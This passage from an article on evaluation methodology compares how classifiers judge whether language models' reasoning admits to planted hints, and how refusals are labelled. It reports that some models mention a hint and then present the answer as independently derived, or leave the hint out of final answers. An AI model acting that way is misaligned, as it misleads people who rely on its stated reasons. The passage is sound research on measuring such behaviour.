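For the professor's opinion, kappa is close to zero because the pipeline labelled nearly everything faithful. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 54% by chance, given how often each used that label. The pipeline alone labelled 883 of these cases faithful, and Sonnet alone labelled 2 faithful. Reasoning can easily mention a professor and then present the answer as worked out independently, so the two definitions often lead to different labels. Reasoning that mentions a grader's expected answer more often uses it as a reason.

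Two labelling methods can produce similar rates while disagreeing on many individual cases. For the grader hint, the pipeline's and Sonnet's rates were only 2.9 points apart because their 543 disagreements mostly cancelled out.

Some disagreements look more like misreadings. In an example for the metadata hint, the reasoning described an option as consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet counted this as a reference to the hidden answer key. Young considers both labels defensible, but the phrase may have nothing to do with the hint. The pipeline's language models also read at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so they would have missed any later admission. The median length for some models was more than 3,000 tokens. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell how often each classifier failed by its own definition.

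### Rankings under two definitions

Changing the classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline with 98.9% and seventh under Sonnet with 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a wide 95% interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models. Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both classifiers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second under both.

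Qwen's fall comes from the cases where the hint was a professor's opinion. In *Lie to Me*, Sonnet labelled only 24.2% of these faithful, compared with 96.4% of Qwen's cases with the grader hint. Qwen apparently mentions the professor almost every time and then presents the answer as its own conclusion. It could therefore count as one of the most faithful models or an average one, depending on why someone reads its reasoning. Someone scanning for signs of outside influence would find the professor, but someone relying on the stated reasons would be misled, since the model had given a different answer before it received the hint.

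The evaluator must also decide which text to search. A rougher keyword count in the same study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the admission in their final answers. Part of the gap may simply be because a short final answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for explanation.

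These choices make published figures hard to compare. Chen and colleagues earlier reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young reported 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the pipeline. The classifier can't explain the whole difference, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been a different version.

### Separating misreadings from definitions

An evaluator can find out why two labels differ by writing down each definition and having the same people label a sample under both. For planted hints, the coders would record whether each case's reasoning mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason. If a classifier's label differs from theirs under the definition it was meant to apply, the classifier has mislabeled the text, and better extraction can help. If its label matches theirs under one definition but not the other, someone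 has to choose between the definitions.

In the refusal data, 401 responses had a human consensus label. Keyword matching mislabeled about 40 of them and WildGuard about 15. Better extraction could in principle remove the remaining errors, but it could not settle the other 49 responses, because the annotators had not agreed on a correct label.

| Finding | Better extraction can fix | Someone has to decide |
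|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Unlisted phrases, apologies followed by help | Whether clarifying questions and partial help count |
| Opinions | Invalid responses, first tokens that differ from the written answer | Whether the model may decline, and which format counts |
| Admitted hints | Unusual wording, admissions after a cut-off | Whether a mention is enough, and which text to search |

Researchers who use a correction formula still have to decide what counts as a refusal, because the formula moves the automated score towards the labels of whoever coded the sample. Coders with a broad definition of refusal will produce a higher corrected refusal rate than coders with a narrow one.

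Young recommends reporting a range across classifiers, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range shows readers that they shouldn't trust a single figure, but not how much of the variation comes from errors. Coders can help more by recording clarifying questions and partial help separately from outright refusals, so that readers can apply their own definition of refusal. Researchers should still choose their main definition before they see the results.
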